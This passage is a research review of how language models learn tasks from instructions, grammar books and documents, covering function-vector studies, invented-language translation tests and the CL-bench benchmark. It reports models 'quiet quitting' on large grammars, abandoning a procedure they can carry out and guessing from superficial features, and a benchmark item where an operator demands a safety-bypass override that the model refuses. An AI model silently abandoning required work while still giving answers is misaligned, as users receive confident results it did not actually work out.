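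They then compared the 20 most influential heads for instructions with the 20 most influential for demonstrations. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Most of the heads differed, but the overlap was far larger than chance would produce. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

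Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector. The effects of instructions were also spread over more attention heads.

Vectors from instructions generally worked much better in instruction-tuned models than in untuned ones, while vectors from demonstrations worked well in both. For some models, Davidson and colleagues took an instruction vector from the tuned version, added it to the untuned version, and got nearly the same accuracy. The untuned model could evidently do the task once the vector was added, so it lacked a good way to get from the instruction to the task.

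Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) later found more overlap by looking for a different kind of component. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they converted the output of each head into the words it most resembled. Some heads produced words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of these heads.

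The criterion was loose because only one of a head's top ten words had to match a list of task words, on at least 10% of prompts. But the heads also had similar effects. When Yang and colleagues inserted activity from either kind of prompt into a prompt that lacked the task, accuracy improved. The heads were more active for successful prompts than for failed ones, and strengthening their activity fixed some failures. So a badly worded instruction may sometimes fail because it activates the right task too weakly.

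Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, reached a compatible conclusion by varying the format of demonstrations. They gave a 70-billion-weight Llama model a prompt in which "salty" could call for a French translation or an antonym, and tried to steer it towards the antonym. A function vector from ordinary English demonstrations made "sweet" much more likely, but one from multiple-choice demonstrations mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, the start of a multiple-choice answer. A vector built from attention heads that responded to the concept regardless of format raised the probability of "sweet" with both kinds of demonstration, although such vectors generally had weaker effects.

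The heads with the largest effect on the answer thus represent the format as well as the task, while other heads represent the task more abstractly. Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on answers and Yang and colleagues by their content, which probably explains most of the difference between 20–35% and 73%. But all these experiments used simple tasks the models already knew, so they are mainly evidence about how a network selects a task.

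### A small network that follows sentences

To test whether an instruction can set up a task a network has never done, researchers need to know everything the network has practised. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, made this possible by training a small network on 50 tasks of the kind psychologists use in the laboratory.

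The network received stimuli through two input channels. Each stimulus had a direction and a strength, and the network had to either indicate a direction or not respond. In one task it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli, and in another the weaker. Some tasks required it to attend to only one channel. An existing language model with fixed weights converted a written instruction for each task into numbers, and a trained layer reduced these to 64 inputs for the small network. Each task's instruction had 15 wordings for training and five for testing.

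Riveland and Pouget trained networks on 45 tasks and then gave them instructions for the other five. These are the average scores on the first attempt at a new task:

| What told the network which task to do | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| Instruction, as a count of its words | 64% |
| Instruction, through GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | 68% |
| Instruction, through large SBERT | 83% |
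| A hand-made code listing the task's components | 88% |

The arbitrary code carried no information about a new task, so the network could achieve 39% using only behavior common to all the tasks, such as waiting before it responds. Performance was 44 points higher with instructions encoded by SBERT, a language model trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences. When Riveland and Pouget swapped the instructions for two new tasks, performance fell most in the networks that had done best, so those networks were using the meaning of the instructions.

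In a harder test, Riveland and Pouget held out several tasks from the same family at once. The score with SBERT fell to 71%, about the same as with the hand-made code (72%). The networks also did worse when instructions contained an "if", partly because such sentences are harder to interpret.

The explanation lies in how the network arranged its activity. Take "choose the weaker stimulus in channel 1" as the new task. The network had practised choosing the stronger stimulus in both channels and the weaker one in channel 2. If the change from "stronger" to "weaker" shifts the network's activity in the same direction for both channels, the four tasks form a parallelogram, and three corners determine the fourth:

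$$\text{weaker}_1 \approx \text{stronger}_1 + (\text{weaker}_2 - \text{stronger}_2)$$

With SBERT, both the instruction embeddings and the network's activity had roughly this arrangement, and the network scored 82% on the new task. With GPT-2, the instruction embeddings did not consistently separate "stronger" from "weaker", and the network scored 6%.

Riveland and Pouget measured the arrangement by training a simple classifier to tell "stronger" from "weaker" in one channel and testing it in the other. Across new tasks, scores on this kind of measure had a correlation of 0.61 with performance. GPT-2's poor result probably doesn't carry over to current language models, which are much larger and have had instruction tuning.

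Todd and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a language model. Given a list of countries, GPT-J could name the capital of the first one or copy an item from either end. They combined the three vectors to make one for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last country:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

The results varied greatly from task to task:

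| Task on the last item of a list | With ten demonstrations | With the task's own vector | With the combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the company that makes the product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector worked better than ten demonstrations for capitals but nearly always failed for antonyms and French. The researchers did the vector arithmetic themselves, so the result shows that GPT-J can sometimes carry out a combined task, but not that it would form the combination from an instruction. The small network formed its combinations from the sentences alone, so it is better evidence that an instruction can assemble a task.

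### Selecting a task or composing one

According to a strict version of the selection theory, a model can only do whole tasks that it was trained on. Riveland and Pouget's network is a clear counterexample, because it performed tasks that they knew it had not been trained on. GPT-4's base-9 results are weaker evidence against this version, because its pretraining data may have included some base-9 sums.

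A supporter of the theory can reply that the network selected from a larger set, made up of all combinations of the components it was trained on. This is reasonable, but it leaves little difference between selecting and composing. Whether a task has a prior of zero depends on what counts as one task. For example, "Choose the weaker stimulus in channel 1" is new as a complete task but belongs to a familiar family.

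Training can make that family very broad. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer simple mathematical functions from examples. As the training functions became more varied, the networks switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for all functions of that type. More variety may also have a drawback. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a training distribution with more weight on rare tasks helps a model identify the right task but makes it generalise worse when training data is limited.

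In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences, each from a different randomly generated "language", and included no human language. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six real languages. After a million bytes of context, the model's prediction loss was 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, compared with 8 for random guessing. Their family of languages gives every possible sequence a nonzero prior probability. However, the model only learned to predict text, and a million bytes is far more than a chapter.

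For a family this broad, the amount of evidence the model needs to find the right member is what matters. If a task has six steps, each one of ten known operations, there are a million ($10^6$) possible tasks, but a model would not need to practise nearly that many. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* that when each of $T$ steps is one of $D$ operations, training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to $D$ can in theory be enough for all $D^T$. The experiment by Cole, Etzel and colleagues, in which people recombined practised rules, had a similar structure.

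If the million tasks are equally likely at the start, the odds against the right one are a million to one. If each demonstration favours the right task 5:1 over every other task, a model needs nine demonstrations to bring the odds to about 2:1 in favour of the right task. An instruction that names the six operations in order can identify the task immediately, because each phrase specifies one step. The model has to know what each name means, and the instruction doesn't make the six steps any easier to carry out.

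Familiar components were necessary in all these experiments. The small network had practised "weaker" and "channel 1" many times, and GPT-J already knew the capitals. This limits learning from a description less than it may seem, because any description has to explain a new concept in words the reader already understands. A reader who knows the words in the alkene chapter's definition of an alkene can build the concept from them. Later definitions depend on that one, so a model that misunderstands it can also misunderstand everything that builds on it.

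## Learning an unknown language from a grammar book

A grammar book and a dictionary should contain everything a careful reader needs to translate simple sentences, so an unknown language is a fairly clean test of learning from a description. Language models can already translate, so only the rules and the words are new. If the language is nearly absent from the training data, a model has little to recall. Experimenters can also give a person the same book for comparison. The test also matters in practice. More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, according to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024), but most have far too little text to train a translation system.

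### Translating with paired rules

The simplest kind of grammar for translation is a list of paired rules. Each rule gives a pattern in one language and the matching pattern in the other. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, used grammars of this kind. Here is a tiny one for English and an invented language:

| Rule | English | Invented language |
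|---|---|---|
| 1. Sentence | noun phrase + verb phrase | verb phrase + noun phrase |
| 2. Verb phrase | verb + noun phrase | noun phrase + verb |
| 3. Noun phrase | the + noun | ka + noun |
| 4. Noun phrase | the + adjective + noun | ka + noun + adjective |
| 5. Noun | cook | dorim |
| 6. Noun | fish | selu |
| 7. Adjective | old | tamo |
| 8. Verb | sees | pavi |

To translate "the cook sees the old fish":

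1. Divide the sentence into "the cook" and "sees the old fish", and swap them (rule 1): [sees the old fish] [the cook].
2. Put the verb after its object (rule 2): [the old fish] [sees] [the cook].
3. Rearrange the noun phrases (rules 3 and 4): ka [fish] [old] [sees] ka [cook].
4. Replace the remaining words (rules 5 to 8): "ka selu tamo pavi ka dorim".

Someone who looked up every word but ignored the first four rules would write "ka dorim pavi ka tamo selu", which has the right words in the wrong order. The mistake is worse without the adjective, because "ka dorim pavi ka selu" is grammatical in this language but means that the fish sees the cook.

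Real grammar books are much messier. They explain rules in prose, with technical terms and exceptions, and illustrate nearly every point with translated sentences. A model that translates well after reading one may have learned from the explanations, from the translated sentences, or just from the vocabulary.

### The Kalamang dispute

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, but it does have a 500-page grammar with more than 1,000 translated example sentences. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the grammar for a test called Machine Translation from One Book, and Google used the same test in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. Both studies compared models with a person who did not speak Kalamang but had the same materials. The models did reasonably well but did not match the person.

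Aycock and colleagues criticized these comparisons because the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and because the person might have learned from the test sentences while translating them. They also objected that in Google's study, the same non-fluent person rated the translations, including their own.

They mainly wanted to know which part of the book had helped. They separated the example sentences and word pairs from the explanations, which make up about four fifths of the text, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations of 100 sentences with chrF++, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

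| Text in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word in the sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations doubled the translation score in both directions, but a plain word list did better with about a ninth as much text. The explanations also mention Kalamang words, so vocabulary may account for much of their benefit. Once the model had the examples, adding the explanations made no real difference to translation into English.

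Gemini scored 3.6 points higher translating into Kalamang with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary too. They plotted the scores for all their prompts against the share of the test's words that each prompt contained, and a straight line fitted the points well. Adding word-by-word annotations to the examples reduced the gap to 0.7 points. A small translation model they trained on only the book's examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 in the other direction.

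The straight-line fit is limited evidence because it rests on a small number of prompts, and because chrF++ gives plenty of credit for the right words in the wrong order, which could hide a modest benefit from the grammar. Still, the results for other languages also suggest that grammatical explanations help little. For Nepali, which Gemini already handled fairly well, no part of a grammar made much difference. For translation into Guarani, the explanations lowered the score from 26.6 to 19.3.

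Grammar did help a little with tasks about grammar, such as picking the original Kalamang sentence over a scrambled version, or glossing, which means labelling each part of a word with its meaning or function. The help came from a linguistic database's summary of the language's features, such as its word order, rather than from the book's explanations. With the examples and this summary, Gemini glossed 46.1% of word parts correctly, compared with 45.4% for the examples alone, 40.1% for the whole book and 21.0% for the explanations. A gain of 0.7 points on 97 sentences is too small to mean much. The gain on scrambled sentences was larger, at up to 3 points.

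Kalamang's grammar and dictionary are online, as *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out, so newer models may have trained on them. If so, they seem to have learned very little. In the no-text control of *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 scored just 12.0 translating Kalamang into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.3 without any text, 25.3 with rules extracted from the grammar book and 27.8 with whole sections of it.

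That is a large gain from rules, although the rules too may have helped partly by supplying Kalamang forms. The other two languages in the study showed no such gain. The extracted rules lowered the score from 22.3 to 21.5 for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect, and from 10.5 to 9.8 for Mandan, a Native American language with very complex words.

### Grammars made to order

Petty and colleagues avoided the problems of real languages by generating pairs of artificial ones. Each prompt contained a complete set of paired rules and a sentence to translate, with no example translations. The words, such as "rofxew" and "tuvrol", were invented at random, so no model could have been trained on them. Each sentence had a known correct translation, so the researchers could measure the share of translations that were exactly right, a much stricter test than chrF++.

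In the main experiment, the source language put the verb before the object and the target language put it after.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| 117 | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 57.5% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| 6,037 | 68.8% | 2.9% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 1.3% |

GPT-5 could clearly use written rules without examples. This contradicts the strongest reading of the Kalamang result, that models cannot learn to translate from a description. It is consistent with what Aycock and colleagues measured, because they tested an older, weaker model on prose written for linguists and asked what explanations add when the model already has examples.

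Most of the rules in these grammars are vocabulary entries. In a 57-rule grammar that Petty and colleagues print in full, 26 rules concern sentence structure and the other 31 are vocabulary entries, a few of them silent. The larger grammars appear to grow almost entirely by adding vocabulary, so the table mainly shows the effect of a longer vocabulary list. The errors fit this, since GPT-5 most often chose the wrong word from the target language (as if translating "cat" into French as "chien"), left a source word untranslated, or omitted a word.

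Longer sentences were harder too. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5 got 95.0% of sentences right when they were about five words long, 75.3% at about 20 words and 73.4% at about 36.

The overlap scores hid much of this. With the largest grammar, GPT-5's translations scored 90.9 on chrF++, although fewer than half were correct. With 4,037 rules, GPT-5-mini's translations scored 65.3, and only 8.3% were correct. Scores in the thirties for Kalamang therefore probably mean that very few sentences were fully correct, though real sentences usually have more than one acceptable translation.

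Three further experiments varied the languages:

- **Word order.** GPT-5 did about equally well whether the target language kept the source order, moved the verb to the end or put the object first. With about 8,000 rules, it scored between 20.8% and 24.6% in all three cases. Smaller models did not cope so well. On the smallest grammars, GPT-5-nano got 89.2% right when the order stayed the same and 12.1% when the verb moved to the end, although it had all the right words 80.4% of the time.
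- **Agreement.** In some languages the verb changes with its subject. One source verb, "lam", becomes "torik" after "I", "toro" after "he" or "she", and "toron" after "they". With only 25 rules, GPT-5 scored 99.6% when neither language had agreement and between 40.0% and 44.6% when at least one did.
- **Script.** With about 8,000 rules, GPT-5 scored 20.8% into Latin letters, 15.0% into Cyrillic and 15.8% into Hebrew. Into Hebrew with vowel marks, it scored zero at every size.

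The agreement result is hard to interpret. When translating out of a language with agreement, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had identical scores on the four smallest sizes of grammar (40.0%, 42.1%, 42.1% and 31.2%), even though GPT-5-mini is much weaker elsewhere. This shared ceiling may mean that some items were faulty or had more than one defensible answer. The zero for Hebrew with vowel marks is also suspicious, because computers can store the same marks in different orders, and an exact comparison would treat those as different words. The models may well have had trouble with both agreement and vowel marks, but probably less than these scores suggest.

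The number of rules is also only a rough guide to difficulty. With about 8,000 rules and the verb moved to the end, GPT-5 scored 48.7% in the main experiment but 21.2% in the word-order experiment. In the agreement experiment, with 10,000 rules and no agreement in either language, GPT-5 scored 72.9% and GPT-5-mini scored 68.3%.

### When a model stops applying the rules

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers increased the number of structural rules instead. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models from spring 2025 a random grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. The task involved no translation. The 200 grammars had up to 500 structural rules, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

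OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 70.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%; guessing would give 50%. Every model fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 structural rules.

A reliable way to solve these problems is to work out which parts of the string each rule could have produced. For a grammar of $G$ rules and a string of $\ell$ symbols, standard methods need an amount of work proportional to

$$G \cdot \ell^3$$

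so a string twice as long takes about eight times the work. A model that applied such a method would have to write far more reasoning for longer strings. The models did write more at first, but the amount peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of what the experimenters allowed, and then declined.

The GPT-4.1 models' visible reasoning shows why. On short strings they often applied the rules properly. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, correctly derived a five-symbol string by trying each way of dividing it. On longer strings the models increasingly guessed from superficial features. One correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that appears nowhere in the grammar.

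Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues infer the same change of strategy in those models from the shorter length of their reasoning. That seems likely, though a model could also have found a shorter method that did not work. Either way, some failures on large grammars happen because the model abandons a procedure it can describe and carry out on small ones, so a wrong answer on a hard item is poor evidence that the model misunderstood the rules.

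### Camlang and the student with the grammar book

Paired rules are much simpler than a human language. Liu and colleagues worked with linguistics students to construct a more realistic language, Camlang, by combining features of existing languages in a new way. For instance, it has vowel harmony like Turkish, and its consonants change at the edges of words as they do in Welsh. Its grammar book has 453 sentences and its dictionary 1,511 entries.

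The test had 47 multiple-choice questions that required only common sense once the reader understood them. One question was what a child who wants to survive needs to do, and the answer was to eat. Each question had six options, so guessing would get 16.7% right on average.

| | English | Camlang |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.1% | 40.4% |
| o3 | 97.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.7% | 46.8% |
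| Human participant | 91.5% | 87.2% |

The models scored on Camlang had the whole grammar and dictionary in context. The human participant, a first-year linguistics student at Oxford, took about 11 minutes per question.

A single Camlang word can combine many parts. "Lichéwcymyśür", which means "when you are answering", has seven, none in its dictionary form. A reader has to undo the sound changes before looking them up. This probably explains why models did no better, and sometimes much worse, when they had to search the grammar and dictionary with tools. o3's score fell from 46.8% to 27.7%. GPT-4o searched for "nosṇa", found nothing, and did not recognize it as "nos" (child) with an ending. It then chose "eat" because the option looked simple, and the answer was marked correct.

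Liu and colleagues had annotators check the written explanations to find out how often a right answer came from understanding. A right answer counted only if the explanation analyzed the question's grammar correctly and completely and made no errors in interpreting the meaning other than omissions. By this standard, GPT-5 scored 19.1% and the student 59.6%. Models may leave out steps they worked through, so GPT-5's score could understate what it understood.

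The results are preliminary, and the human score comes from one unusually well-prepared linguistics student. With 47 questions, GPT-5's score could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. But the gap between GPT-5 and the student is about 40 points, so random variation in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The size of the dictionary doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-5 could handle artificial vocabularies of similar size when the words kept their dictionary forms.

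### Working out which rule applies

A model given the right grammar rule must still identify where it applies. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, tested how much it helps to do this step for the model. The task was to translate sentences into English from Xibe, a language of northwest China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. Linguists had already marked each word's class, its endings and the word it depended on.

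A program turned these analyses into a step-by-step guide to each sentence. Each guide started with the smallest groups of words, gave the grammar rule for combining them, and left blanks for the model to fill in with their meanings. For "ka selu tamo pavi ka dorim", the guide would begin by identifying "tamo" as an adjective that describes the noun before it, and leave a blank for the meaning of "selu tamo". The verb would come only after the model had filled in "old fish".

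In the comparison prompt, the same dictionary entries and relevant rules appeared as a plain list. Another model rated the translations from 0 to 100. For Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, the guide raised the average rating from 43.2 to 65.1 for Chintang and from 59.7 to 63.3 for Xibe. Most other models improved too.

Part of this gain must come from the linguists' analysis, since a plain list of rules does not show which word depends on which. Pei and colleagues also trained models to write the guides themselves, but this worked much less well. On Chintang, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 24.4 with the plain list and 45.6 with a ready-made guide, but only 26.4 after it was trained to write its own. It learned the guides' format but filled them with wrong analyses. People had done the hardest stage by hand, as in several programs that predate language models.

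### What written rules add to examples

Puzzles in the style of the Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, reverse the task by giving the solver a few sentences with translations from which to infer the rules. Liu and colleagues note that tests built from such puzzles tend to isolate one feature of a language, whereas a grammar book covers the whole system.

The invented language from earlier shows the difference. Suppose a solver knows that "selu" means "fish" and otherwise has only these two examples:

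- "ka selu pavi ka dorim" means "the cook sees the fish"
- "ka dorim pavi ka selu" means "the fish sees the cook"

Once that one noun is known, the solver can work out the other words and the order of subject, verb and object from the examples. The examples don't show where an adjective goes, so without rule 4, which gives its position, the solver would have to guess how to say "the old fish". Examples provide both vocabulary and common patterns to copy, while rules are most valuable for sentences that no example resembles.

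This may be why explanations added so little for Kalamang. The test sentences were short and easy, so the examples probably covered most of the patterns those sentences required. A fairer test of a grammar book would use sentences whose constructions appear in the explanations but in none of the examples. Petty and colleagues showed that rules can be sufficient without any examples, but they did not test whether rules and examples together work better than either alone.

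There is no single size at which written rules stop helping. GPT-5 had little trouble with a few hundred vocabulary entries. At around 4,000, it got between 37% and 80% right, excluding agreement and Hebrew with vowel marks, though the 80% came from grammars with 5,000 rules. With about 8,000 rules, most of its scores were between 15% and 25%. The rules were still helping at that size, because without them a model could produce an invented word only by luck. For GPT-5-mini, the benefit had almost disappeared by that point in the main experiment.

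Structural rules seem to stop being useful much sooner. In the recognition experiment, the models were guessing by the time they had about 500 rules, although none of them was as strong as GPT-5. A human language needs a vocabulary of several thousand words and a lot of structure, so the models of 2025 could not have used a complete grammar and dictionary reliably. Stronger models released since then probably have higher limits.

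## Learning rules, procedures and subject matter from a document

A grammar book contains mostly rules and vocabulary. A chemistry chapter also has concepts, facts, procedures and exceptions, and an exercise may need any of them. The large test that comes closest to this case is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026. It has 500 documents with invented, altered or obscure material, and 1,899 tasks based on them. The documents cover four kinds of content:

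- subject knowledge, such as how a newly created financial instrument works
- rule systems, such as a new game or mathematical system
- procedures, such as a product manual or the workflow for organising a conference
- data and simulations, such as measurements from an experiment, where the model often has to infer a pattern or law

The text for a task, including the instructions and the question, averages 10,400 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or very roughly 8,000 English words. The longest has 65,000 tokens. Each document comes with about four tasks on average, and half of all tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

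Experts also wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics, for each task. For example, one rubric requires the response to give the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as stated in a particular source. A model solves a task only if its answer passes every rubric.

### One item: a drone delivery

One document is the manual for a drone delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. It lists the functions that control navigation, payload and safety. The model has to turn operators' requests into strict pseudocode, using only functions in the manual. The model must also refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative.

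In this task, an operator urgently wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator also demands that the model bypass the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`. To answer correctly, the model has to:

1. look for that function in the manual, and refuse to use it because it isn't there
2. work out which documented functions a lawful delivery needs, including `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the safety chapter makes compulsory
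3. fill in the drone's number and the destination
4. write out the complete workflow

Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the override. But its alternative workflow never requested airspace, even though its explanation mentioned an error code from the manual. The model also didn't fill in the drone's number or the sector. It passed only two of the four rubrics, so it got no credit for the task.

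Dou and colleagues conclude that models can easily consult a document to spot a violation but struggle to find what they need for a more complex task. The missing airspace request fits that description, but the other omission doesn't, because the drone's number and the sector were in the operator's request. So a model can fail a CL-bench task for reasons that have little to do with learning from the document.

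### Results in early 2026

Dou and colleagues tested ten leading models in their reasoning modes, with three attempts per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%, and the average was 17.2%. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5.1, scored only 18.1%. It had trouble following chains of cause and effect in long documents and often broke constraints stated in them. Other researchers have since got similar results for GPT-5.1, including 21.1% in *From Context to Skills* (2026).

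| Kind of content | Tasks | Average length in tokens | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Rule systems | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17% |
| Procedures | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% | 19% |
| Data and simulations | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% | 12% |

Dou and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that inferring laws from data is harder than applying stated rules. That may be true in general, but the detailed results are mixed. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, more than its average for any of the other three kinds of content. Its average for the whole category was low because it did worse on the other parts, including observational data (16.8%). Most models also scored below 11% on simulated environments, which may be hard for reasons other than having to infer a law. The texts in this category were the longest,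 which could account for some of the gap.

Some of these tasks also need no new law. One item lists the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and asks at what angle it entered. The electron moves at a steady speed along the z axis, so the field points that way. Between the first two rows of data it moves 1.275 units along that axis and 0.649 units sideways, which gives

$$\text{angle} = \arctan\left(\frac{0.649}{1.275}\right) \approx 27.0^\circ$$

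Anyone who knows school physics could work this out. The document adds only the measurements and some rules about presenting the answer. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed the task because it didn't state the units of the positions or explain why it assumed that direction for the field.

Scores varied just as much within the other categories. All ten models solved over 29% of tasks on legal and regulatory rules, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved under 15% of tasks on new mathematical systems. Scores on legal advice, which is categorized as subject knowledge, were much lower than on legal and regulatory rules, by more than 25 points for Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max. Dou and colleagues point out that the regulatory documents resemble reference manuals, in which a model can look up an explicit provision. To give legal advice, it has to identify the parties, weigh the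 evidence and decide which principles apply. As with the grammar books, a model apparently gains little from having the right rule if it can't tell where the rule applies.

### Ignoring the text and misusing it

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. One answer can contain several errors, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Type of error | Share of GPT-5.1's failures | Range across ten models |
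|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the document | 55.3% | 55–66% |
| Misused something in the document | 61.5% | 60–66% |
| Broke a format rule | 35.3% | 33–46% |
| Refused to answer | 1.4% | 0.3–3.3% |

Models with higher scores tended to ignore the document in a smaller share of their failures, but misused it in about the same share. They also failed less often overall, so misuse fell from about 52% of all answers for DeepSeek V3.2 to 47% for GPT-5.1, a slight improvement in applying the document.

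The two errors are also hard to tell apart. Gemini 3 Pro's workflow left out the airspace request, which looks like ignoring the manual. But the error code in its explanation suggests it had used the relevant part of the manual and then failed to act on it.

### Document length and reasoning effort

Most models solved 25–35% of tasks when the document had up to 4,000 tokens, and 5–10% when it had more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest documents, solving 16.2% of the tasks.

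Length alone may not explain this decline, because long manuals usually contain more rules and exceptions, and more of the long documents probably came from the hardest category. Dou and colleagues did not compare short and long versions of the same document. Padding a short manual with irrelevant pages would show how much of the decline comes from length.

More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% at its lowest reasoning effort and 23.7% at its highest. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gained the most (5.7 points), while GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing and got worse on some kinds of content. The benefit was often minimal for short documents and larger for long ones, perhaps because a short document leaves little to search for and the remaining errors come from misunderstanding it.

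### What the all-or-nothing score hides

If a model passed each rubric with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of solving a task with $n$ rubrics would be

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,n}$$

With $p = 0.92$ and $n = 16.6$, this gives about 25%, which is close to GPT-5.1's score of 23.7%, but GPT-5.1 satisfied fewer than 92% of the requirements. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, passed 76.0% of the rubrics and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If the rubrics were independent, a model that passed 76.0% of them would solve only about 1% of tasks.

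The difference arises mainly because passes and failures cluster. A model that misunderstands a central rule will fail many rubrics on the same task, and one that understands the document well may pass them all. In an invented example, a model that passes 98% of rubrics on an easy 30% of tasks and 67% on the rest would pass about 76% of rubrics overall and solve about 22% of tasks, close to the real figures. Tasks also differ in how many rubrics they have. At 76% per rubric, a model would solve a task with four independent rubrics a third of the time.

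The same study describes most failures as near misses, which seems a bit generous. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one rubric on 281 tasks, about a fifth of those it failed. Allowing one missed rubric per task would raise the model's score considerably, to about 37%, but it would still fail most tasks.

The study classed 55.4% of the rubrics as requirements about how to answer, such as the format, the order of steps or the checks to carry out, 22.6% as content, and 22.0% as ambiguous. Suppose a document explains how to monitor a stream of numbered events, and the user asks for a log of anomalies. If a reserved number is missing, the log must contain the exact phrase `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that notices the missing number but describes it in other words fails.

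The study traced 95.5% of these requirements to the document or task, and 71.6% to an explicit statement. Only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's question alone, so the model has to pick up the rest while reading.

The study concludes that these requirements are a key bottleneck, but its figures suggest that they cause so many failures mainly because there are so many of them. GPT-5.1 passed a slightly higher share of these requirements (76.7%) than of the content rubrics (73.4%).

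### The judge and the missing human score

GPT-5.1 marked all the answers, including its own. Dou and colleagues also had two other models mark answers, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 over 90% of the time. Human annotators checked 100 of GPT-5.1's judgements and found over 90% accurate.

High agreement is less impressive on a test where most answers fail, because two judges who fail nearly everything will often agree by chance. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up with the same kind of scoring, corrects for this using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its three judge models agreed on 93.0–94.5% of answers, but chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, so kappa was between 0.71 and 0.77. That is good enough to separate a score of 24% from one of 13%, but a difference of one or two points means little.

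CL-bench has no human baseline because, Dou and colleagues explain, the experts who wrote the documents would be biased and other people might lack the background to understand them. They suggest testing novices after a fixed study time. Until then, nobody knows how far models are behind people on these tasks, although Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as something humans do naturally. People would probably fail many tasks under the strict scoring too. Someone who satisfied 95% of the requirements would solve only about 43% of tasks if the misses were independent, and more if they clustered.

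### Ways to get higher scores

If models fail on requirements scattered through a document, collecting those requirements first should help. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* tested a four-step method. Without ever seeing the rubrics, the model lists what the document requires of an answer, writes the answer with the list in view, checks the answer against each item, and fixes what it got wrong.

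Most of the improvement came from making the list. A list from a different task lowered GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 19.8%. When the model wrote its answer first and made the list afterwards, it scored 23.7%, so the list seems to help mainly by shaping the first draft. Twelve existing methods, many of which search the document or ask the model to criticise its own work, scored between 19.0% and 23.3%.

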